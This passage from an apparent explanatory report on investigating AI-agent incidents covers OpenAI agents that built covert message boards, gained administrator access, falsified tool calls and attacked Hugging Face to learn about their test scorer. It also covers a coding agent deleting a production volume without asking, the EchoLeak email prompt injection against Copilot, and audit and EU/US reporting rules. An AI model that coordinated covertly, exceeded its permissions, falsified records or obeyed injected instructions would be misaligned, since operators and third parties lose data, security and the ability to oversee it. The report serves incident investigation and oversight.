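A shared credential alone would have been weaker evidence, because agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in public, where an unrelated attacker could have found them too. The network name and the storage account make a coincidence very unlikely. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the name. If it was before 17 July, Hugging Face held evidence pointing to OpenAI while the two companies were discussing a different question.

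### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI then let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days on site over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run its models.

| Visit | Traces available | Message-board entries | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Too uncertain about the data for confident conclusions |
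| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Could sort messages by type, but not judge how sophisticated the cooperation was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Could follow projects from agent to agent |

Agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. METR reassembled the 1.2 million entries into roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages, with some left unclassified. Anyone comparing reports on the incident needs to check whether each author counted entries, files or messages.

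OpenAI had selected the first 285 traces by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face, and this kind of search tends to find activity that the company already knows about. During its second visit, METR tested how much was missing by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could find which agents had written only three of those. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. In a larger sample of about 300 messages about the attack, OpenAI matched 25% to the available traces and estimated the true share at roughly 30%. Most of the attack had therefore come from agents whose traces METR had not seen.

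For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied all 1,196 ExploitGym traces from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's location and the prefix agents put on their messages. METR repeated its test on the combined set and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages. For another six, it identified a likely author but did not find the action, and for the last one it could not identify an author. A table in METR's report lists seven messages with only a likely author instead of six, which would bring the total to 101.

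If METR identified 99 of the 100 authors correctly, the true share of correct identifications is between about 95% and nearly 100%, with 95% confidence. METR's conclusion, "well over 95%", is slightly stronger than the sample justifies. The 93 located actions suggest that the traces contain between 86% and 97% of the activity on the board. METR separately estimated that 3% to 4% of the agents' activity had disappeared when their working environments reset, which is consistent with that range.

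METR used the additional traces to correct some basic misunderstandings. Many messages on the board contained the word "PHASEONE", which METR had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was the name of an agent, usually one that assigned work to the others. With the traces of both writers and readers, METR could follow those assignments, and found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with this agent. METR learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified some of the tool calls in their own traces, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

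### Putting times on the actions

The traces contained approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times within the time and computing power available. METR looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for example by running the `date` command, and estimated the times in between from the number of steps.

Suppose an agent sees 14:00 at step 100 and 14:30 at step 160. Step 120 is a third of the way between them, so its estimated time is 14:10. But if step 101 was a download that took 20 minutes, the remaining steps took only 10 minutes in total, and step 120 happened at about 14:23. The method works well when the known times are close together.

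METR tested its method for estimating times by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where times were easy to estimate. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. METR's times were off by a few seconds for the 10 it had read directly from the trace and by up to a few minutes for the 10 it had estimated.

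The estimated times are accurate enough to show that hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face on 11 July, but not always to establish which of two agents did something first. One falsified tool call seemed to date from before the message board existed. METR thinks the trace was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or the call was not falsified.

Even exact times can conflict if investigators define an event differently. OpenAI dates the first write to the new board to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, whereas METR dates the board's first message to about 23:00. METR also reports that the founding agent discovered it could create folders in Artifactory seven hours before it used one to ask for help. OpenAI probably counted a test folder as the first write, while METR counted the first request for help as the first message. An investigator who merged the two timelines without noticing this would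 record two start times for the same board.

### What the agents could do and what they did

Investigators next compare what each identity was allowed to do with what it did. According to OpenAI, agents built their first message board in May with credentials the company had given them, without exploiting any flaw. They had permission to write to Artifactory because nobody had expected them to use it to write to each other. Later, however, agents obtained administrator accounts by defeating a control. Calling all of this "unauthorised access" would hide the fact that a change of permissions alone could have prevented part of it.

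Many of the agents also shared one Artifactory credential until the repair in July. Like the PocketOS token, it could not show who had used it.

When investigators assess effects, they have to separate what happened from what could have happened. OpenAI confirmed that agents had replaced a trusted software image in Artifactory with one of their own. Later test runs could have loaded it, but OpenAI found no evidence that another run had. OpenAI also reports that, at Hugging Face, agents ran commands on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

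### Three kinds of cause

With a timeline and a list of effects, an investigator can start testing explanations. Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for this, based on methods from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from a pilot's mistake to working conditions, supervision and management. They sort possible causes of an agent incident into three kinds. For PocketOS, the framework might produce these hypotheses:

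| Kind of cause | What it covers | Hypothesis for PocketOS | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, standing instructions from the developer, and the software around the model | Cursor's software did not require approval for a destructive web request | System documentation, change logs and logs of each software component |
| Contextual factors | The task, tools and information in that particular run | A token meant for managing domains could also delete volumes | Task text, retrieved files, and each tool's permissions, instructions, errors and state |
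| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or carry out an action properly | The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging | The model's reasoning, responses and actions |

Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, and Ezell and colleagues treat them as results of the other two kinds of cause. The term refers to flaws in an agent's observable behavior and does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

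The table shows how "agent error" and "excessive permissions" can both describe the same deletion. PocketOS would have kept its volume if the agent had asked Crane before deleting it, or if the token had worked only for domains. The two descriptions lead to different repairs by different people. A company that accepts only "agent error" may switch to another model and leave the token as it was, so another agent or a badly written script could use it to delete data. If the company accepts only "excessive permissions", it still has an agent that guesses about deletions and will do so again wherever it legitimately has the power to delete.

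Ezell and colleagues also list which records help with which kind of cause. They mark a model's reasoning and actions as useful for all three kinds, but user prompts and outside information as useful only for contextual factors. The second category seems too narrow, because an investigator who suspects that an agent overlooked a warning needs the document containing the warning as well as the agent's reasoning.

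Under one proposal, an incident report would contain less than the developer keeps. It would identify the exact model and system version, describe the tools, and include redacted logs. The developer would keep the full logs, change histories and details of each tool's state before, during and after the run, and give them to investigators on request. For severe incidents, investigators would get access to the same version of the model in the same environment, on site or through a special interface.

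Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could conclude that the software had failed to filter the instructions, but not whether the model mistook them for the user's or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Those are different cognitive errors, and investigators would need to see the model's reasoning to tell which one occurred.

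The paper does not test whether two investigators would classify the same incident the same way, and its authors expect the list of causes to need additions. The list is most useful as a checklist that keeps an investigator from stopping at the first plausible cause.

#### Applying it to the Hugging Face attack

A contextual factor stands out. Some ExploitGym tasks appear to be impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents with such tasks went looking for others. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

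(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

The association is strong, but differences in working time might explain it. Agents that can't solve their task may keep working longer than agents that can, and OpenAI also found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to join the board. To separate the two explanations, an investigator could give agents solvable and unsolvable tasks and make them all work for the same length of time.

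There is also evidence of system factors. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply during training. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products reduced a model's tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI changed both together and does not name the model it tested, so the result supports a system factor but does not identify which one.

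Investigators can use the agents' reasoning to help identify the cognitive error. METR found that agents often recognised that the attack lay outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the framework's terms, this is a failure of decision-making rather than understanding, so stating the task's limits more clearly would probably have helped less than an investigator might expect.

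### Using AI to investigate AI

Most of the 1,300 traces were very long, many of them millions of tokens, and three people could not read them in six days. So METR delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran twelve searches across the full set, each for a particular behaviour, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR used roughly $300 of OpenAI's credits per trace, which few operators could afford for an ordinary incident.

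These AI analysts made mistakes that took the researchers some time to notice. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of traces. METR checked samples by hand, but both the messages and the analysts' reports were hard to interpret. It also didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches.

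More worryingly, the analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR had a second analyst review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the submission. An investigator who read only these summaries would have thought the attack much milder than it was.

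GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved and made up about 5% of the attacking agents. METR did not notice it lying when it analyzed the records but is not confident that it would have noticed. Using another company's model would have reduced this conflict of interest, though that model could still have made the same kinds of error. Investigators can also add traces containing known events and count how many of those events the analysts find. This would have been especially useful for falsified tool calls, since METR's search missed at least one that the researchers knew about.

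Even so, METR says an investigation like this would have been infeasible in the time available without AI. The findings are strongest where a search led to an exact message or action that a person could check. They are weaker when they concern how common something was, or when a search found nothing.

### Who could see what

No party had the whole record:

| Evidence | OpenAI | Hugging Face | METR and Redwood |
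|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' reasoning and actions | Yes | Only what reached its systems | About 1,300 traces |
| Message board | Yes | No sign of access before the companies compared evidence | 1.2 million entries from the main board |
| Hugging Face's systems | What agents copied or reported, and what Hugging Face shared | Yes | Timelines from both companies |
| OpenAI's infrastructure | Yes | No | Only through data it requested |
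| The main model | Held it, but closed to researchers | No | No |

Hugging Face could work out what had happened to its own systems, and it cut off the agents' access on 13 July without knowing why they had broken in. OpenAI had a record of the agents' reasoning but learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's public announcement. OpenAI could have read the messages about the attack while it was happening, but nobody there was looking at them.

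The outside researchers reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI limited what they could examine and publish. It set the dates they could study and supplied the data. It could also remove non-public information from their report, and it allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. It also admits that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected its judgement during drafting and editing, although it stands by its findings. A regulator with legal powers to demand records would not have to make that compromise, though Ezell and colleagues point out that regulators may lack the technical expertise to analyse the records.

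### Questions the investigators left open

OpenAI and METR published on the same day, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand. Their accounts differ on some points, including the number of Hugging Face credentials that an agent found on 10 July, which OpenAI puts at 14 and METR at two. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the task solutions, while METR concludes that agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many already believed that their tasks had no solution. The motive affects the repair, since hiding the solutions better would not deter an agent looking for information about the scorer. METR's version explains more of the messages, but it relies on traces that AI analysts selected and summarised.

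A report should also distinguish between a search that found nothing, a question nobody examined and one that nobody could answer. METR searched for agents that had deleted messages from the board and found only failed attempts. But agents had gained control of the machines running the board a day before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, so METR does not rule out changes made after that. METR did not examine whether agents used the same board to attack other companies, which was outside its scope. Nobody could test how the main model would have behaved with a solvable task, because the model was locked away.

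The end of the attack is also partly unexplained. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR had identified as the most important coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process killed them, but it did not examine the ends of their traces, and OpenAI's list of key events does not include the stoppage. Hugging Face did not shut out the remaining agents until the following day.

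## What auditors test and what regulators require

An auditor starts with a control, such as "no agent changes production without a recorded permission", and tests it against a whole year of changes, whereas an incident investigator starts with one harmful event. The auditor usually establishes the full population of changes, draws a sample, inspects the approvals, and then carries out the control again on the recorded inputs, which is called reperformance.

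### Finding all the changes

Suppose an auditor tests this control for the company with the scaling agent. The company's decision log lists 11,952 permitted changes for the year. Every item sampled from that log will have a decision record, because the log consists of decision records. The sample has to come from a source that records changes even when the control fails. The cloud provider's log is a good choice, and it contains 12,000 changes made with the agent's credentials.

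The auditor also needs to know how the company exported the provider's log. A search that skipped one Region would produce a list that looks complete but is missing changes, so the auditor should watch someone run the export or rerun it. AWS's event history covers only 90 days, so an auditor who arrives in January can't see changes from before October unless the company has been storing the log itself.

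Matching the two lists leaves 48 changes (0.4%) without a decision record. Some may be innocent, such as changes made by an engineer who borrowed the agent's credentials, but the auditor needs an explanation for each one before saying that the control worked.

### What 60 changes can show

Many auditors would not match all 12,000 changes. They would draw perhaps 60 at random and look for a valid permission behind each. Suppose they find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

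(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The sample therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 4.9%. A set of 12,000 changes could still include more than 580 failures. A single failure in the sample would raise the bound to about 7.7%.

| Changes tested, none failing | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

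If all 48 unmatched changes in this example are failures, the true failure rate is 0.4%, and a random sample of 60 changes has a 79% chance of containing none of them. That may be acceptable for a control over routine resizing, but random sampling is a poor way to look for a rare deletion, because a lost database counts the same as one extra node. If only 30 of the year's changes deleted storage, the auditor can check all 30 and sample the rest.

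The bound also applies only to the period sampled. If policy v42 replaced v41 in November and 10 of the 60 changes came after that, the bound for v42 alone is about 26%. Changing the agent's model raises a similar problem, since the new model may generate requests that the old one never did.

For changes that needed a person's approval, the auditor checks whether the approver had the authority, whether the approval came before the change, and whether the request on the screen identified the right resource. The time taken to approve can also show whether plans were reviewed. An engineer who approves one long plan in two seconds may have read it earlier, but fifty such approvals suggest that engineers were approving plans without reading them.

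### Repeating every decision

International Standard on Auditing 500 defines reperformance as the auditor's independent execution of a control that the organisation originally carried out. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, ranks reperformance as the strongest of four kinds of test, followed by inspecting documents, observing staff and asking questions. By that ranking, asking an AI agent to explain a deletion it made produces the weakest evidence.

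Auditors usually reperform only a sample because the work is slow, but policy replay is fast enough to recheck every permission decision for which the records survive. At Fatmi's median of 2.24 milliseconds per decision, re-evaluating all 11,952 decisions would take about 27 seconds. Fetching the right snapshots and policy versions would take longer, and some may be missing. Checking every decision that can be replayed eliminates sampling error for that group. The auditor should also include denied requests, which never reach the provider's log, because the engine may have wrongly refused an urgent repair.

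The auditor has to run the replay independently. If the company runs it and reports a 100% match, the auditor has only inspected the company's report. In a stronger test, the auditor runs the replay on their own copy of the engine and checks the policy text against a hash they received earlier in the year.

Even then, all 11,952 decisions could match while the other 48 changes never passed through the policy engine. An auditor who reports only the match rate would give a perfect score to a control that an old administrator token can bypass. Coverage needs a separate figure, which here is 11,952 of 12,000, or 99.6%.

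A matching replay also does not test whether the rules are sound. Auditors distinguish between a control's design and its operation. Policy v41 operated correctly when it allowed the cut from 12 nodes to 6, but its design was faulty because it set no limit on the age of a utilisation reading. To find that fault, an auditor has to read the policy and look for what it omits.

### When EU law treats an agent as high-risk

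Most of the record-keeping duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. The infrastructure entry in the Act's Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The EU narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026. Under Recital 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for automation, performance optimisation or service efficiency, which include most infrastructure agents, do not have one. But the final text on EUR-Lex adds Article 6(1b), under which a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

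| Agent's job | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing an online shop's server pool | Almost certainly not | It optimises performance, and a failure would cost sales |
| Controlling fire alarms in a cloud data centre | Probably | The Act's original recitals give this as an example of a safety component |
| Setting the pressure in a city's water pipes | Probably | A failure could endanger people |
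| Editing firewall rules at an electricity company | Unclear | The original recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity, but a failure might cut off power |

Vendors will rarely intend a general coding agent for safety uses. If a water company connects one to its pumps anyway, the company may become the provider under Article 25, with all of a provider's duties. The original vendor must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. A vendor can avoid this duty by putting that restriction in its terms, and the water company would then have to reconstruct incidents in software that it did not write and has no right under that article to examine.

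The Omnibus also delayed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law start on 2 August 2028. An agent already on the market on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amended text does not specify whether replacing the underlying model is a significant change, which could matter a great deal for agents whose vendors do so several times a year.

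### What the logs must contain

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer (the organisation using the system under its own authority) monitor it in use. The *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the text with the new dates.

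Article 12 does not list the fields an infrastructure agent should record. As the AAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out, providers must determine what to record from their risk assessment and the system's purpose. The article gives a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list omits the software version, so records that satisfy it may not be enough to repeat the match.

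Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. The Omnibus did not change the wording of either article.

The six-month retention duty covers the AI system's logs, not the logs of the cloud account it changed, which AWS and Azure keep for only 90 days by default. If someone discovers a bad change after 120 days, a company that has done only the minimum may have the agent's record of the request but no provider record of the effect. The company needs to match the two retention periods itself.

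### Reporting before the facts are in

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Better Regulation's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* gives a deadline of 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the authorities.

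It is difficult to establish in two days whether a disruption is irreversible. PocketOS's founder believed for more than a day that his recent data was gone, and then Railway restored it. PocketOS is not critical infrastructure, but a water company could easily be in the same position. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, which is probably the only kind an operator could honestly send while its cloud provider is still looking for a backup.

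The same article also requires the provider to tell the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect later analysis of the cause. A vendor that rewrites an agent's instructions on the first evening could breach this rule unless it has first told the authorities and kept the old version.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists the article as applying from 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act. One of the postponed parts contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems has therefore begun sixteen months before the Annex III classification applies, and it is hard to see how an authority could enforce it against an infrastructure agent in the meantime.

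Two other EU laws already set deadlines for reporting incidents, whether or not AI caused them. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive that member states apply through national law, covers sectors such as energy, transport and cloud services. The European Commission has proposed changes to NIS2, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes them as still under negotiation.

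| Stage | DORA, major incident | NIS2, significant incident |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it | 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
| Fuller report | 72 hours after the first notice | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
| Final report | One month after the fuller report | One month after the fuller report |

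The cloud provider's log entries usually arrive within minutes, so an operator with good logs can identify the request, the credential and the resource in a first notice sent within a day. But NIS2 requires that notice to also state whether the operator suspects a malicious act, and the provider's log looks the same whether an agent or a thief used a valid token. Only the agent's trace is likely to show quickly which of them used it, and the tool vendor may hold that trace.

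Within 72 hours, the operator should be able to run a policy replay and check the dependent systems if the inputs exist. Another company may not yet have answered a request for records.

The final report has to address the root cause, and a month can be tight for a complicated incident. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July 2026. If the NIS2 reporting period had started that day, the final report would have been due around 23 August. METR's third visit, which corrected several basic misunderstandings, ended on 16 August. A smaller investigation, such as twenty counterfactual runs like those that tested the misleading page about unattached volumes, would fit comfortably into a month if the operator still had the trace and access to the same model.

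DORA's four-hour limit also depends on the firm's own classification of the incident, which uses criteria such as clients affected, duration and data lost. A firm that does not yet know whether its backups survived may be unable to classify the incident, which is why DORA has a separate 24-hour limit.

An operator may be subject to several of these regimes at once. Article 73(9) of the AI Act reduces the overlap for providers of Annex III systems who already have equivalent reporting duties under EU law. Under the AI Act, they have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If NIS2 counts as equivalent, an electricity company that built its own high-risk agent would report a power cut under NIS2 alone.

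### Rules about changes, whoever makes them

For most infrastructure agents, general rules on IT changes matter more than the AI Act. Article 9 of DORA requires financial firms to have controls that ensure every change to their information systems is recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified. It makes no exception for changes by software. The detailed rules under DORA also require firms to keep the people who approve changes independent of those who request or implement them. An agent that approves its own requests would be hard to reconcile with this requirement, as would two agents that share one administrator.

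Electricity companies in the United States have more specific duties. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes mandatory standards for the power grid, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves. Version 4 of its standard CIP-010 requires companies to keep a baseline for the more important computer systems that support the grid. The baseline lists the operating system or firmware, the installed software, the open network ports and the security patches. The company must:

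- authorise and document any change that departs from the baseline
- identify beforehand which security controls the change could affect, and verify afterwards that it has not harmed them
- update the baseline within 30 days of completing the change
- for the systems with the highest impact, look for changes to the baseline at least every 35 days, and document and investigate any that nobody authorised

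Companies must generally keep the evidence for three years, six times the AI Act's minimum for logs.

Like the first step of the auditor's procedure, the 35-day check starts from the machines and works back to the paperwork. If an agent opened a network port through a forgotten credential, the check could reveal the port even if the agent's log had no record of it. But if the agent opened the port on day 2 and closed it on day 5, a check on day 35 would show no deviation from the baseline. Agents can make and reverse changes in minutes, so a company that uses them would do better to compare configurations continuously.

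The baseline also would not normally include the number of nodes in a server pool or the rows in a database, so the standard suits an agent that installs software much better than one that deletes data.

### Duties on the developers of frontier models

The rules on changes apply to the organisation that runs the infrastructure. Other laws apply to companies that develop the most capable AI models, whether or not those companies operate any agents. An incident can fall under both sets of rules, only one, or neither.

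Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (European Commission, 2025) treats this duty as separate and does not cover it. If an agent at a water company shut down the pumps because of a fault in the model, the agent's provider might report under Article 73, the model's developer under Article 55, and the water company under NIS2. Each would hold different evidence, and somebody would have to combine the reports.

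California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. A Michigan bill introduced in 2025 would require yearly outside audits.

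These laws would rarely produce records of an ordinary infrastructure change. California's definition covers, among other things, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. A deletion like the one at PocketOS is far below that, so the company would have to rely on its vendor contracts to get the trace.

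Governments may also share incident reports with each other. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) covers a pilot that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed on 28 October. He argued that lessons from serious incidents should not stay within one company or country. The proposal creates no duty to keep records.

### What the Singapore Consensus asks for

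Singapore has also brought experts together on what agents should record. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of several leading AI companies, contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It is explicitly "not a policy document", and nobody has a legal duty to follow it. The third of the ten principles in its companion report on agents is auditability, meaning that authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards.

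It divides the work as follows:

| Who | What they should do |
|---|---|
| Agent developers | Log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, and give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them |
| Deployers | Fit the logging to the agent's setting, protect the logs, make alterations detectable, and use alerts from the logs in responding to incidents |
| Whoever coordinates several agents | Keep the records coherent across agents and organisations |

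For the server pool, this would preserve the agent's request and the provider's response. The guidance for developers and deployers does not mention the policy version or a snapshot of the facts behind a permission decision, so an operator could follow it closely and still be unable to replay the permission check. The 35% utilisation figure might count as one of the "inputs" if the agent read it, but not if only the policy engine read it.

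Under the request for reasoning, developers should record how an agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. A developer can store what the model wrote about these things, but tests that give models hints show that models often leave out what influenced them. A field labelled "influence of retrieved documents" could therefore give an auditor more confidence than the evidence justifies.

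Bengio and colleagues also see regulators converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. This overstates the law, at least in Europe. Article 12, which they cite as the most explicit example, requires automatic recording but does not mention tamper-evidence or reconstruction.

### Whether the law should require replay

The binding rules described here require logs, documented changes, approvals, checks and reports. None requires anyone to replay a decision or an agent's run, so an operator can often comply with records that show a permission check happened but are not enough to repeat it.

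Under its new powers in Article 75a, the AI Office can order a company to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary, and to provide access to an AI system and explanations of it. Such an order could preserve the material for a replay, though it could not recover a snapshot that nobody had stored. The power mainly covers systems whose model and software come from the same company, so it would not reach a case like PocketOS, where Cursor ran Anthropic's model. The Omnibus also leaves most critical-infrastructure systems to national authorities.

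A closer precedent in financial regulation comes from the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which requires swap dealers, firms that trade a type of financial contract, to keep all the information necessary for a "comprehensive and accurate trade reconstruction". The rule concerns trades rather than infrastructure, and it requires sufficient records rather than a replay. But it defines those records by what someone must be able to do with them, whereas Article 12 describes broad purposes and leaves the provider to choose the fields.

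The best argument for a replay duty is that it would expose missing records before an incident. If an operator has stored only hashes of its snapshots, a quarterly test of 20 random decisions will fail at the first one. Without a test, the operator may not discover the gap until a regulator is waiting for an explanation. A replay also lets an outsider check a decision without relying on the operator's account of it. Storage is a minor obstacle for permission decisions. At 64 kilobytes each, the size Fatmi used in testing, snapshots for 12,000 changes a year would take up less than 0.8 gigabytes.

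However, operators could easily meet a badly written duty without improving anything. A policy whose only rule is "allow every request" replays perfectly, and a script could score 100% by reading back the stored result, as with He and Yu's test. A law would need to specify what the replay must recompute and from which inputs, and to set separate rules on coverage and on what the policy should forbid. Otherwise, a board or regulator might take reassurance from a high match rate even though the agent bypasses its controls every week.

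A general requirement to support full run replay is harder to justify. The recordings can contain customer data, and data-protection law limits how long a company may keep personal data. Small companies would have to build or buy recorders that researchers have mostly tested on their own examples. A law that prescribed today's methods in detail could also discourage better ones.

A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. It could apply only to actions that delete data, remove security controls or interrupt an essential service. For those actions, the operator would have to store enough information for an independent party to recompute the permission decision. The operator would also keep a fuller trace for a shorter period, and extend that period after an incident. In the scaling example, the operator would store the node count, the utilisation figure, the time of the reading and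 the text of policy v41 each time the agent shrinks a pool that runs payments. Operators would find the list of covered actions hard to apply because, like PocketOS, they do not always know what a credential allows.

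## Using past actions to test and improve the rules

An operator that keeps replayable decision records for auditors can also use them to test a new rule before enforcing it. The operator reruns the old requests and facts under the proposed policy and checks which decisions change.

### Replaying old requests under a new policy

Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a tool that tests proposed changes to access permissions against past access attempts. The tool evaluates each attempt from the last 90 days under both the current policy and the proposed one, then lists the attempts whose outcomes differ. Uber built a similar tool because permission changes lacked the safeguards that code changes have. One mistaken change had left Uber Eats customers unable to modify their orders.

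Both tools replay the current policy instead of relying on the outcomes in the log. Suppose an engineer removed a permission in August and a colleague proposes an unrelated rule in September. Comparing the new rule's results with July's logged outcomes would make the rule appear to cause refusals that come from the August change.

People then review the differences. At Uber, an author who removes a permission can see the report after about 30 seconds, and a reviewer sees it beside the proposed change. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) recommends the same step for agents, using a "decision diff" that lists which actions the new policy would newly allow, deny or send to a person.

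Reviewers should check which actions a policy change newly allows, even when the change seems stricter. In an example from CapFence Labs' *Replay Engine Model*, the old policy requires approval for transfers above 1,000, and the new one denies transfers above 2,500. A recorded transfer of 5,000 goes from requiring approval to being denied. But the new policy, as printed, has no clause for a transfer of 2,000, so that transfer might now go through without approval, and replaying only the 5,000 transfer would not reveal this.

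*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) requires advance review only for changes that loosen a policy. Restrictions take effect immediately, because a refusal creates no new security risk. Immediate effect makes sense for revoking a stolen token, but a refusal can still cause an outage. Uber automatically starts a replay for each removal, and removals make up about 10% of its manual policy changes.

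A replay can also be inconclusive. Google Cloud's tool reports a result as "unknown" if, for example, the policy contains a condition, which the tool cannot evaluate. Reviewers should count these results separately, not as unchanged. The tool also won't run if there are more than 5,000 access logs. Uber saves space by storing only distinct combinations of who did what to which resource. Such records can show that a service would lose access, but not how many requests would fail or whether a server pool was at 35%.

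### A rule that would deny 120 actions

Suppose the company with the scaling agent wants to deny any change that relies on a utilisation reading more than two minutes old. It replays 10,000 past actions, 12 of which caused incidents:

| | Caused an incident | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule denies | 9 | 111 | 120 |
| New rule allows | 3 | 9,877 | 9,880 |
| Total | 12 | 9,988 | 10,000 |

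The rule catches 9 of the 12 harmful actions (75%), but only 9 of its 120 denials (7.5%) are correct. The second figure is low mainly because harmful actions are rare. The rule denies just 1.1% of the harmless actions, but there are so many of these that it still wrongly denies 111.

More accurate checks have the same problem. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which an AI classifier decides whether an action may proceed. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that in Anthropic's benchmarks the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of real traffic and missed 17% of real actions that overstepped what the user wanted. At those rates, it would stop about 10 of the 12 harmful actions in the example and block about 40 harmless ones, so only about 20% of its denials would be correct.

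Requiring approval instead of denying the action makes false alarms cheaper. Suppose an engineer needs an hour to make each wrongly denied change by hand, and an approver needs five minutes per request:

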